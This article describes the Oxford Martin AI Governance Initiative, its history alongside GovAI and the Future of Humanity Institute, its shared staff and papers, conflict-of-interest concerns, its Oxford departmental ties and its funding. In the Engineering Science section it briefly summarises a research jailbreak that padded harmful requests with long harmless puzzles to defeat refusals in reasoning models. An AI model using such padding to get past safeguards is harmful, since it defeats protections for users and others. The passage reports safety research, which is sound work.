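# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its ties to GovAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the University of Oxford

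## How the three organizations began, 2005 to 2023

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute at the University of Oxford, opened in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and closed on 16 April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI in 2018. It studies AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. GovAI left the university in 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit. In September 2023 the Oxford Martin School, an Oxford body that funds and houses interdisciplinary research programmes, launched the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) to work on the same subject. Robert Trager and Maike Osborne direct AIGI.

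### James Martin's money and the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI owed its start to the donor James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and turned to writing about the future. In the early 2000s, he was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, a post his *Curriculum Vitae* dates to 2003 to 2005. He heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. People at FHI liked to tell of a dinner at which Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin. *The Misfit Prodigy*, by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), retells the story but also reports Bostrom's view that there was no single turning point.

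In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it, paid through the James Martin 21st Century School (later the Oxford Martin School), funded a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years. On its first web page, FHI described itself as "part of" that school. The page listed four research programmes, on global catastrophic risks, human potential, the ethics of enhancement and the impact of future technologies. It mentioned artificial intelligence once, as an example in the last programme.

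According to FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, puts the School's share of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60%, with the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplying 20% each.

The 60% figure seems to leave out research grants, such as the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The School's £2.5 million is 60% of roughly £4.2 million, which is about what the School, Amlin (£0.9 million) and the private donors (£760,000) gave in total. The School was still FHI's largest single backer in its first decade. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, later overtook it, giving FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3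 million in 2018. The second grant alone was more than five times everything the School had paid.

FHI's first money came from the School, but administratively it was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and held its grant accounts. This seems to have been because Bostrom already belonged to the faculty when he pitched the idea to the university. He held a professorship there from 2008. FHI also spent its early years "inside and alongside" the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, as Sandberg puts it, sharing an office building with the centre's philosophers. Faculty staff assessed FHI's candidates from the beginning, and they interviewed Sandberg in 2005.

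FHI was an awkward fit in a philosophy faculty because it wanted engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists. Sandberg recalls that senior appointments of people from other disciplines were "nearly impossible to arrange". By its later years, FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, according to Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. This mismatch is the background to one of the two explanations of why GovAI left.

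### Bostrom's second programme, and Osborne's part in it

The £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 came through the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology rather than going to FHI itself. The programme began in 2011, and Bostrom directed it until 2014 while also running FHI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School's direct funding ended in 2012, two years before the funding in Sandberg's figures ends. Both dates can be right if the programme money counts as indirect funding.

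The programme studied long-range technological change and its possible effects on society. Its best-known product was a study of jobs by Carl Frey and Maike Osborne (Michael Osborne in many sources), who found a new way to analyse which occupations machines could take over. Their work led to the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls "widely cited (and misunderstood)". The paper appeared in a journal in 2017, and its title refers to how "susceptible" jobs are to computerisation. The 47% figure is therefore about what machines could do, and is not a forecast that nearly half of all workers will lose their jobs.

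Osborne, now one of AIGI's two directors, did this work in a programme that Bostrom ran and that Sandberg treats as part of FHI's history. Sandberg also lists Osborne among the "FHI staff" whom the UK parliament invited to give evidence or present.

Osborne's connection with the Oxford Martin School goes back to the early 2010s. His connection with FHI came through a programme in which the School and FHI overlapped, which is weak grounds for calling him a product of FHI. Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy placed the programme "within the Oxford Martin School" and listed it separately from FHI. The research on jobs later continued at the School, first in its Programme on Technology and Employment and then in its Programme on the Future of Work.

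### From a Yale research group to GovAI

FHI researchers were thinking about AI governance before they had a team for it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a race between AI projects that can each trade safety for speed, and found that competitors have reason to do so when the winner takes everything. Bostrom lists a 2013 version of their paper. GovAI began at Yale in 2016 as the political scientist Allan Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group. Ben Garfinkel, who leads GovAI today, was a founding member of the group.

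Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program. The reasoning at FHI, in Sandberg's telling, was that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. Somebody would still have to get safe methods into use, and that was a separate set of problems. The programme's output came quickly:

- Dafoe's research agenda for the field, published in 2018
- a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which grew out of an FHI workshop the year before
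- Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study of China's AI capabilities, which disputed several common beliefs about competition between China and the United States

In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI replaced the programme, still inside FHI and still under Dafoe. It grew into the largest team at FHI, which had around 40 staff at its peak.

GovAI's publications give different dates for its founding. The history on its website gives 2018 and treats the Yale group and the Oxford programme as predecessors. In the introduction to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), written at the start of 2026, Garfinkel puts the founding "ten years ago", which dates it to the Yale group. If GovAI began at Yale, it existed before its connection with Oxford and joined FHI, which hosted it, in its second year.

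### Two explanations of GovAI's exit

GovAI left the university in 2021, in June according to an entry titled *Centre for the Governance of AI*, last edited in July 2022. GovAI explained its departure at the time, and Sandberg gave a second explanation three years later.

GovAI explained its decision to become a nonprofit in an announcement to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It wrote that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but that the university had told the centre Dafoe could not hold that post and an Oxford one together. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on Dafoe's university appointment, so the centre would lose its place in the university if Dafoe went to DeepMind.

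The announcement also gave reasons why leaving Oxford was a smaller change than it sounds. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because of "much lower administrative overhead" and partly because it would have more room to expand. Most of its members were also by then at other universities, companies and think tanks.

Sandberg writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". Later in the report, he blames the university's bureaucracy in general. He does not cite Dafoe's move to DeepMind as a reason.

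The two accounts partly agree. Both give administration as a reason for leaving, and the complaint had a basis in earlier experience. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails sent to get a single small grant paid into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty had also frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. GovAI's announcement does not mention the freeze, which would have been a problem for a growing team.

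GovAI and Sandberg disagree about what triggered the departure. GovAI said the centre left when it did because the university refused one man a dual appointment, and that bureaucratic overhead made a nonprofit attractive once staying had become difficult. Sandberg said the overhead was the cause. Treating the refusal as a piece of bureaucracy does not quite reconcile the two accounts, because GovAI attributed it to the university, while Sandberg blames the faculty. GovAI also did not give Oxford's reasons for the refusal, which may well have included concern about a conflict of interest. A reader commenting on the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one of them helped to lead it, and GovAI replied that it had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts.

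GovAI's account of what triggered its exit deserves more weight than Sandberg's, because it was written at the time by the people who made the decision and is specific enough that Oxford could have contradicted it. But it was also written politely, by an organization that still needed the university's approval before several FHI researchers could work with it, so it may well understate the friction. Sandberg warns at the start of his report that it will not be unbiased, and he wrote it just after FHI's long quarrel with the faculty ended with FHI's closure. That quarrel may have influenced his one-line explanation of GovAI's exit. GovAI was probably willing to leave because of the friction, and left when it did because of the DeepMind job.

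### Where GovAI went

When GovAI announced its relaunch as a nonprofit, it was still working in the same Oxford building as FHI, and it thanked FHI and the university for "an excellent initial home". Garfinkel, its acting director, was also a research fellow at FHI and head of FHI's AI governance team. Trager, who would later co-direct AIGI, was on GovAI's core staff as head of strategic modelling. Dafoe stayed on as GovAI's president and advised it from DeepMind.

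GovAI was not yet a separate legal entity either. It relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives money and handles administration for a project. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its sponsor at the relaunch. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes its separation in 2024 from the charity Effective Ventures, then its sponsor. The separation gave GovAI its present structure, in which a US nonprofit with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code controls a British subsidiary. The subsidiary is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for UK nonprofits because it has no shareholders. Dafoe left the board in the same reorganization.

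GovAI planned to move its UK staff from Oxford to central London in mid-2025, to recruit from a larger pool and be nearer to policymakers, and its next annual report describes the London office as in use. GovAI had by then spent about four years in Oxford after leaving the university, and AIGI opened in the middle of that period. GovAI also ran its first fellowship in Washington, DC, in 2025 and intended to build up its staff there. Its *Privacy Policy*, last updated on 14 July 2026, describes the organization as based in the United Kingdom and the United States, with registered offices at 20 Old Bailey in London and in Newark, Delaware. Its recruitment notice *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* states that some staff are in the European Union.

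### The School launches AIGI

On 4 September 2023 the School announced AIGI alongside two other new research programmes, one on recovering metals from volcanic plumes and one on climate policy. According to the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* (2023), AIGI would "anticipate the risks of AI" and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation that deals with the problems while keeping the benefits. Charles Godfray, the School's director, explained the timing by saying that recent advances in AI were "challenging our existing governance mechanisms".

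Neither GovAI nor FHI appears in the announcement, and AIGI was not the legal successor to either. GovAI had left Oxford two years earlier and was running its own programmes under a charity outside the university, while FHI stayed open for another seven months. AIGI began as a new programme of the Oxford Martin School, which had provided the money to start FHI eighteen years earlier.

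## People and papers shared by AIGI and GovAI

Robert Trager is the strongest link between AIGI and GovAI. He co-directs AIGI, and in November 2026 GovAI still listed him as its International Governance Lead. AIGI's profile of Trager lists both titles and a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

Trager's AIGI post is the broader of the two. In 2024 AIGI worked on five subjects: the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models), technical AI governance, international AI governance, the social impact of new technologies, and AI governance in China. Trager also speaks for the group in public, and he gave nearly 100 talks in 2024, according to AIGI's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024). At that year's AI Seoul Summit he argued for an international reporting regime covering AI developers and compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. He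 also curated and moderated the first AI Governance Day at the United Nations' AI for Good Summit in Geneva.

Trager leads on one subject at GovAI. GovAI's profile of him, written when he was a political science professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lists arms control, nonproliferation and the construction of international orders among his interests. At both AIGI and GovAI, he draws on his expertise in how rival states reach agreements over dangerous technology, and applies it to AI.

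It is unclear whether GovAI pays Trager. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists him among its "core researchers" as of May 2024. That group includes both GovAI staff and academics whom GovAI does not employ but who are "heavily integrated with the team". Trager already had his Oxford posts by then, so he was probably one of the academics. If so, his GovAI title describes a long-standing collaboration rather than a second job.

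The arrangement allows AIGI and GovAI to list the same work. Six of the works on Trager's AIGI profile also appear among the outputs that GovAI reported for January 2023 to March 2024. They include *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for regulating the most capable models, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. GovAI's list covers everything that its researchers "authored or contributed to", so it can include papers that GovAI neither commissioned nor published.

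### Six names on both staff lists

Six people are on both AIGI's staff list of April 2026 and GovAI's list of November 2026. AIGI's list has 61 names without repeats. GovAI's has 90, made up of 60 team members, 26 affiliates and four board members.

| Name | Title at AIGI, April 2026 | Title at GovAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Trager | Co-Director | International Governance Lead |
| Ben Garfinkel | Postdoctoral Researcher | Executive Director |
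| Elias Groll | Research Affiliate | Senior Research Editor |
| Andrew Sutton | Research Affiliate | Affiliate |
| Allan Dafoe | Visiting Fellow | Affiliate |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Visiting Fellow | Affiliate |

In July 2026, the Oxford Martin School's profile of Ben Garfinkel gave his title as "Postdoctoral Researcher" and then introduced him as the director of GovAI. AIGI's profile has the same text. A postdoctoral researcher usually holds a junior academic job just after a doctorate, but Garfinkel, as GovAI's executive director, runs an organization with a team of 60.

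Neither Oxford profile mentions any duties at AIGI. According to GovAI's profile, Garfinkel is responsible for setting GovAI's direction and making its key decisions, so GovAI is evidently his main job. The Oxford title may be little more than an academic tie to the university where he did his DPhil, although "postdoctoral researcher", unlike "affiliate", normally means a paid post.

Groll may have left AIGI before he started at GovAI, since the two staff lists are seven months apart. AIGI's profile describes him as a student on the Blavatnik School's master's course in public policy who used to be a journalist at *Foreign Policy* and CyberScoop. GovAI's profile gives the same career history but lists the master's degree as finished.

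Sutton, a former banker, is affiliated with both AIGI and GovAI. By July 2026 he had become a visiting fellow at AIGI, according to its profile of him, which also mentions his GovAI affiliation. GovAI describes him as an AIGI visiting fellow. He is developing AIGI's work on AI and the financial system, which covers how AI could make markets, lending or payments fail and how investors and lenders might reduce the risks from AI. Dafoe and Barnhart both work for Google DeepMind, so neither AIGI nor GovAI is their main employer.

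The overlap between AIGI and GovAI is small by headcount but much larger at the top. Six of the 61 people on AIGI's list, about a tenth, also have ties to GovAI. Most people on the list have only a loose connection with AIGI: 42 are affiliates of some kind, and nine are visiting fellows or senior advisers. The other ten have titles that suggest a regular post, and they include Trager, one of AIGI's two directors, and Garfinkel, the head of GovAI.

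### Researchers who moved between the two

Comparing two lists misses people who changed jobs before the second one. At least four others have held posts at both organizations.

Ben Bucknall came to GovAI as a winter fellow and became a research scholar there. For a time he was also an AIGI affiliate, and the Oxford Martin School's *Ben Bucknall* lists both positions. By December 2025 he had left GovAI and was taking a DPhil in engineering science at Oxford, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. He remained an AIGI affiliate. In 2023 he and Trager wrote a paper on how much access outside researchers need to the most advanced models, which AIGI and GovAI both list.

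Claire Dennis, a former US diplomat, was a GovAI research scholar in May 2024, and GovAI's team page still listed her as one in August 2025. By December 2024, AIGI was also calling her a research affiliate. In 2024 she led a workshop that AIGI held with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how governments could reach a scientific consensus about AI risks. Leonie Koessler was also a GovAI research scholar in May 2024. By that December she was an AIGI research affiliate, on secondment to the European Union's AI Office.

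In November 2025, Miro Pluckebaum was a programme specialist at GovAI while also helping AIGI with strategy and research management, according to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). A year later, GovAI no longer listed him. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at AIGI, was also on GovAI's board in August 2025 but had left the board by November 2026.

The design of GovAI's programmes probably explains much of this movement. Its research scholar posts are one-year visiting positions, so scholars soon need another position, and AIGI is a natural choice for those who want to stay in Oxford or keep working with Trager. Researchers can also hold an AIGI affiliation alongside a job elsewhere. Bucknall, Dennis and Koessler had all been scholars in the same year. Their moves suggest a shared pool of researchers more than an agreement between the two organizations to exchange staff.

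### Ben Harack

Harack is a DPhil student in international relations and a DPhil affiliate of AIGI, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. He is not a member of GovAI, though he works with its people on the subjects it covers. He studies whether AI could trigger a world war and how to prevent one. He previously spent a decade in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and manager.

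Neither AIGI's profile of Harack nor his department's mentions a post at GovAI, and he is not on GovAI's staff lists of May 2024, August 2025 or November 2026. His documented link with GovAI is co-authorship with Trager and with several GovAI researchers.

The clearest example is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which AIGI published in 2025. Harack wrote it with Trager, Dennis, Barnhart and others, including GovAI's two most senior researchers at the time, Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung. Anderljung was then GovAI's director of policy and research.

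Much of Harack's other work has no obvious GovAI connection. In 2025 he was one of the main writers supporting Charles Martinet, an AIGI research affiliate, on *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. As Harack explained it to his department, the blueprint argues that mid-sized economies cannot compete alone with the United States and China and should build frontier AI together. Otherwise they would have to depend on one of the two for AI or do without it and fall behind.

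### Four papers and who claims them

Four papers from 2023 to 2025 show how the two organizations share credit. Trager is an author of all four.

The first is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and ten others. It proposes harmonising countries' rules for non-military AI through "jurisdictional certification", which assesses a country's system of oversight rather than individual companies or models. The co-authors included Lennart Heim, a GovAI researcher who had moved to the research organization RAND by May 2024, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who later joined GovAI's board.

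AIGI published the paper, and its research overview, *International AI Governance*, describes it as AIGI's own earlier work. GovAI lists the paper among its 2023 outputs and gives it a page on its website. The paper is dated August 2023, slightly before the Oxford Martin School announced AIGI, so Trager was publishing under AIGI's name from the start.

Heim was lead author on the second paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that governments regulate AI partly through compute providers. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that many developers have to rent it, so providers can see and influence what those developers do. Providers could keep systems secure, keep records, verify customers' identities and work out what kind of computation a customer is running. AIGI compares them to banks, which governments already rely on to check customers and report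 suspicious payments.

GovAI counts the paper as one of its outputs, and AIGI introduces the idea in its 2024 newsletter with the words "We proposed". Both claims are reasonable, because Heim had done his earlier work on computing power at GovAI and was still an adjunct fellow there after leaving for RAND, and Trager was directing AIGI.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* is a research agenda. It explains what technical AI governance is and why it matters, sorts the field into categories, and lists unanswered questions. AIGI calls it "our agenda-setting paper" and presents it as part of the case for expanding its technical programme, including its funding for DPhil students. The paper came out in July 2024, after the period that GovAI's report for 2023 covers.

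AIGI has the strongest claim to the fourth and longest paper. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask how states could check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. A state may reject a deal it would otherwise want if it cannot tell whether its rivals are cheating. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more arms control agreements possible, including the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

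The report makes the problem deliberately hard. Its authors assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms will quickly get more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They then sort possible agreements by how well states could verify them:

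- States could verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project today.
- They could also verify transfers of knowledge or chips today, provided that the sender accepts the risk of misuse.
- They cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.
- Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, for technical and political reasons.

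The hopeful finding about data centres depends on hardware. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. In one scheme, states would install special-purpose verification devices in their data centres and jointly build another data centre that all sides had checked. This shared data centre could test whether a computation had followed the rules without revealing its secrets. Harack has since made the case to a wider audience in *AI Verification* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

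Ten of the report's 27 authors give AIGI as an affiliation. None of the 27 gives GovAI, not even Trager, who lists AIGI and the Blavatnik School. Several did have earlier links to GovAI. Bucknall had been a research scholar there, and Miles Brundage, Janet Egan, Jenny Xiao and Sumaya Nur Adan had written or co-written pieces that GovAI listed for 2023. But people in AI governance often write together, and the other authors came from institutions including Stanford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It would be a stretch to call the report a joint product of AIGI and GovAI.

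AIGI's first publications, including the 2023 paper, drew on GovAI's researchers and also appeared in GovAI's records. By 2025, AIGI could produce a major report mostly with its own affiliates and a wide outside network, and Trager was the main remaining connection to GovAI.

### Google DeepMind employees at both

The involvement of Dafoe and Barnhart raises a concern about independence from the AI industry that GovAI also faced in 2021, over a plan for Dafoe to help lead it while working at DeepMind.

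In a comment on *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the reader who questioned that plan wrote that it looked like a severe conflict of interest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price. The conflict would therefore extend to everything GovAI did, or chose not to do, about regulation. The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet is obliged to maximise its share price, but stood by the main objection.

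GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, and that its policy work so far had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less of it. This only partly answered the reader, who was also worried about what GovAI might leave out. GovAI then listed some safeguards it was likely to adopt. People with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decision concerned, for example if GovAI ever ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. Its board would not have a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia.

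GovAI's later written rules were stricter on recusal. Its *Conflict of Interest*, a policy from when Effective Ventures was still its fiscal sponsor, required anyone with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision. Anyone with a strong conflict also had to avoid giving opinions that could bias it. The policy named Dafoe's two roles as a reason for care, left final decisions to Garfinkel in most cases, and ruled out donations from for-profit companies.

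Dafoe chaired GovAI's advisory board when GovAI wrote the policy. He is now one of GovAI's 26 affiliates, four of whom work at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, AIGI's profile of Dafoe still listed him as a GovAI board member, which was out of date.

Dafoe has been a visiting fellow at AIGI since 2024, when he joined through an Oxford Martin School scheme for people from outside the university. Barnhart, who was on GovAI's core team when it relaunched as a nonprofit, is also a visiting fellow. She is a senior research scientist working on frontier AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to her AIGI profile. AIGI discloses both fellows' employers, and the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe* lists his company job directly under his name.

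The objection of 2021 was mainly about who led GovAI, so it applies less to two visiting fellows who do not run AIGI. But AIGI does work that affects their employer. Marta Ziosi, who leads AIGI's research on best practices, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed. She also led a comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards, a project similar to those for which GovAI promised recusal. The 2025 paper on AI summits is a more direct case, because Barnhart, a Google DeepMind employee, helped write AIGI's advice on international policy.

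## AIGI's ties to Oxford's departments and its funding

AIGI's directors both hold posts elsewhere at Oxford University. Trager is a senior research fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, and Osborne is a professor in the Department of Engineering Science. This is normal at the Oxford Martin School, which pays academics from different parts of the university to work together for a few years.

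### How a Martin School programme works

The Oxford Martin School chooses programmes by competition. Oxford academics set out an idea in two pages, and the School's management committee asks a few of them for a full proposal. In October 2025 the School announced four new programmes, chosen from more than 60 ideas.

The Oxford Martin School put out a call for proposals three months after AIGI's launch, and the call's terms are the best guide to what AIGI was probably offered. According to the School's *Research funding* (2023), earlier programmes had lasted one to five years, and a new one could receive up to £1 million. Directors had to have a permanent contract or a senior fellowship that would outlast the research. The School expected to pay for part of their time, ideally one day a week for the lead director.

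A director therefore needs a secure job at Oxford before the School will provide any funding, and keeps that job when the funding ends. The School does not support research outside the university, so an independent nonprofit such as GovAI is not eligible.

Later calls have been more specific. For the 2026 round, the Oxford Martin School's *Opportunities for research funding* requires at least two applicants from different departments, and projects lasting two to five years with budgets of £250,000 to £1 million. The limits on length and budget are the same for 2027, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School*.

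The Oxford Martin School recruits and administers AIGI's central staff, while the directors run the work. The School's September 2023 job advertisement, *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, describes a manager who would report to Trager and also have a "professional reporting line" to the School's head of administration and finance. School staff would help with personnel matters, computing, grants and accounts. FHI, by contrast, had depended on the Faculty of Philosophy for its hiring and grant accounts.

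The manager's duties also included finding possible funders and helping to write proposals, so AIGI was looking for outside money from its first weeks. The Oxford Martin School encourages this by asking applicants how their project would continue once the School's funding ends. The School estimated in *Finding new ways to tackle global challenges* that its programmes had attracted more than £100 million of further funding in 15 years.

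When the Oxford Martin School launched AIGI, it did not say how much money it would provide or for how long. The manager's post was for three years, which suggests a first term ending in about autumn 2026, but the School could have committed money for as long as five years. It does not appear to have announced a renewal, so it is unclear whether it has renewed its support.

AIGI has not closed. In July 2026 the Oxford Martin School listed FHI among its former programmes, but not AIGI. In November the School was advertising two-year research posts at AIGI, which would run until late 2028 or beyond. An outside grant pays for the project those researchers will join, so the posts are evidence that AIGI will continue, but not that the School still funds it.

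### The Blavatnik School, the Internet Institute and the politics department

AIGI's link with the Blavatnik School is mostly Trager's fellowship there. Oxford lists him under the school in its events listings. In October 2023 he spoke at an online discussion that Brianna Rosen of the Blavatnik School organized about the upcoming AI safety summit. Groll, an AIGI affiliate, took his master's degree at the school. These links are between individuals, and there is no sign of a joint programme.

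The Blavatnik School also does its own AI research, including a project led by Rosen and Ciaran Martin on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project* records a gift of $264,666 over two years for this work and does not mention AIGI. Open Philanthropy funds AIGI through a separate grant.

AIGI says it held a full-day workshop on standards for frontier AI in 2024 with the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for the study of the internet and society. This is the clearest link between the two. Standards are agreed specifications for things like how a developer should test a model or manage its risks. They have since become a larger part of AIGI's work. Marta Ziosi's team on best practices covers technical standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the risks of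 models that companies use internally before releasing them.

Ziosi and the doctoral student Kayla Blomquist are the people most likely to connect AIGI with the Internet Institute. AIGI's April 2026 staff list includes both but gives no departments, so it does not show whether either also belongs to the institute.

The same list has 14 DPhil affiliates. Seven work on technical AI governance, and the other seven mostly study politics, law and society. Of these, Harack is in the politics department, and Luise Eder is at the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, where she researches how regulators form judgements about AI risk. Some of the remaining five (Blomquist, Sihao Huang, Julian Jacobs, Elisabeth Siegel and Scott Singer) may also be in politics.

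This group's work is often international. In February 2025 Blomquist and Siegel went to the AI summit in Paris to present a report on AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country whether or not it has paid. AIGI produced the report with the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise.

AIGI offers less to doctoral students in politics than to those in technical subjects. The DPhil funding in AIGI's *Technical AI Governance* is for students in the computer science and engineering departments. A politics student can be an affiliate and write papers with Trager, but affiliation does not include funding for fees.

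AIGI also recruits political scientists from well beyond Oxford. Its *Call for Applications* (2026) invited 15 to 20 social scientists to learn about AI through monthly online sessions and a conference in Oxford that October. Applicants needed no technical background. Participants could afterwards compete for small research grants and for "course buyouts", which pay a university to release an academic from teaching.

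### The Department of Engineering Science

AIGI's closest tie is with the Department of Engineering Science, where Osborne, an AIGI director, is Professor of Machine Learning. AIGI also has a laboratory, a course, doctoral students and staff it pays there. In March 2025 AIGI and the department launched the Technical AI Governance (TAIG) programme to train researchers who understand both how AI systems work and how governments might regulate them.

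Fazl Barez joined AIGI at about the same time to lead its work on AI safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. By November 2025 Barez had taught AIGI's first course, "AI Safety and Alignment", in the department. According to AIGI, the course drew a larger audience than expected.

One of Barez's papers from that year shows why this technical work matters for governance, because it gives regulators a reason not to treat longer reasoning as a sign that a model is safe. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Barez and colleagues padded harmful requests with long, harmless puzzles, and the attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on four of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Earlier research had suggested that longer reasoning might make such models better at refusing harmful requests.

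Barez also runs the department's Technical Safety & Governance Lab. The lab's other principal investigator is Trager, a political scientist, which is unusual in an engineering department. In June 2026 the lab had twelve members, including its two leaders, research assistants and a visitor. Five of them had been on AIGI's staff list in April: Barez, Trager, the postdoctoral researcher Isaac Friend and the doctoral students Ben Bucknall and Lucas Irwin.

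AIGI funds some of the department's jobs. In September 2026 the department advertised for a programme officer to support TAIG's students, organize events and help with grant proposals. AIGI would fund the post for three years, according to the University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) offered a one-year post in the department, also funded by AIGI, with a possible second year. The researcher would study AI systems that keep learning and check whether they retain their safety properties as they change.

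AIGI pays for additional staff and students in the department. In return, it gets engineering supervisors, computing facilities and a department that can admit doctoral students.

### How a technical DPhil place works

Students seeking a TAIG studentship apply to Engineering Science or Computer Science in the usual way, then tell the programme's manager, who makes sure a TAIG panel reviews the application. AIGI's *How to Apply?* sets out this procedure for students starting in 2026. The department and the panel decide separately, so a student needs both a place on the degree and AIGI's agreement to fund it.

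There are two routes, which AIGI's *Studentship Structure* describes:

- On the direct route, the student proposes a research project at the start, and coursework is optional.
- On the other route, the student joins Oxford's doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) and takes a year of advanced technical courses. AIGI matches the student with a governance project.

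Every student has one supervisor from Engineering Science or Computer Science and another who specializes in governance, policy or law. According to AIGI's *Why TAIG?*, the studentships are fully funded, and each student also gets money for computing. AIGI monitors the projects through Barez, its postdoctoral researchers and affiliated faculty to keep the work close to its priorities. These include the governance of computing infrastructure, the evaluation of models, information security, and audits that do not expose private data.

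The AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, for a student starting in October 2025, covered course fees and a tax-free stipend. Osborne would supervise the technical side, and a supervisor from AIGI would cover policy. The student would look for ways to check how a developer had trained a model and to let outsiders audit it without seeing confidential material.

A similar place is open for October 2027, supervised by Osborne and Trager. The AIMS CDT's *Industry studentships* advertises it beside one from the software company MathWorks. Much like an industrial sponsor, AIGI helps to pay for a student and has a say in what the student works on, though it is not a company.

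AIGI has roughly met its target for student numbers so far. In December 2024 it expected to fund seven DPhil students a year. By March 2025 it planned for four to eight a year, according to the *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025). In November 2025 it welcomed seven: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul.

AIGI does not appear to have published the size of its 2026 intake. Its *Technical AI Governance Programme* listed eight DPhil affiliates in June 2026. Six were from the group AIGI welcomed in autumn 2025, and the other two were Bucknall and Aidan O'Gara. Applications for 2026 had closed but the academic year had not begun, so the list does not show how many students started in autumn 2026.

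### Who pays for AIGI

Open Philanthropy was FHI's largest backer in the institute's later years and is the largest known funder of AIGI. In March 2025 it recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years to create AIGI's technical programme. The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, according to *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) by Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so newer sources may use that name.

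The grant is worth more than £1 million a year. The School's December 2023 funding call offered each programme at most £1 million in total, so AIGI probably gets much more from Good Ventures than it ever got from the School that launched it. But the grant is for the technical programme, and Good Ventures does not list AIGI's work on diplomacy or China among the grant's purposes.

The grant may be too short to support AIGI's later students. It runs for four years from March 2025, so it ends in early 2029, but a student who starts a four-year DPhil in October 2027 will need support until 2031. AIGI may have set money aside for this, or the university may have agreed to cover the gap. Otherwise AIGI will need to renew the grant or find another funder.

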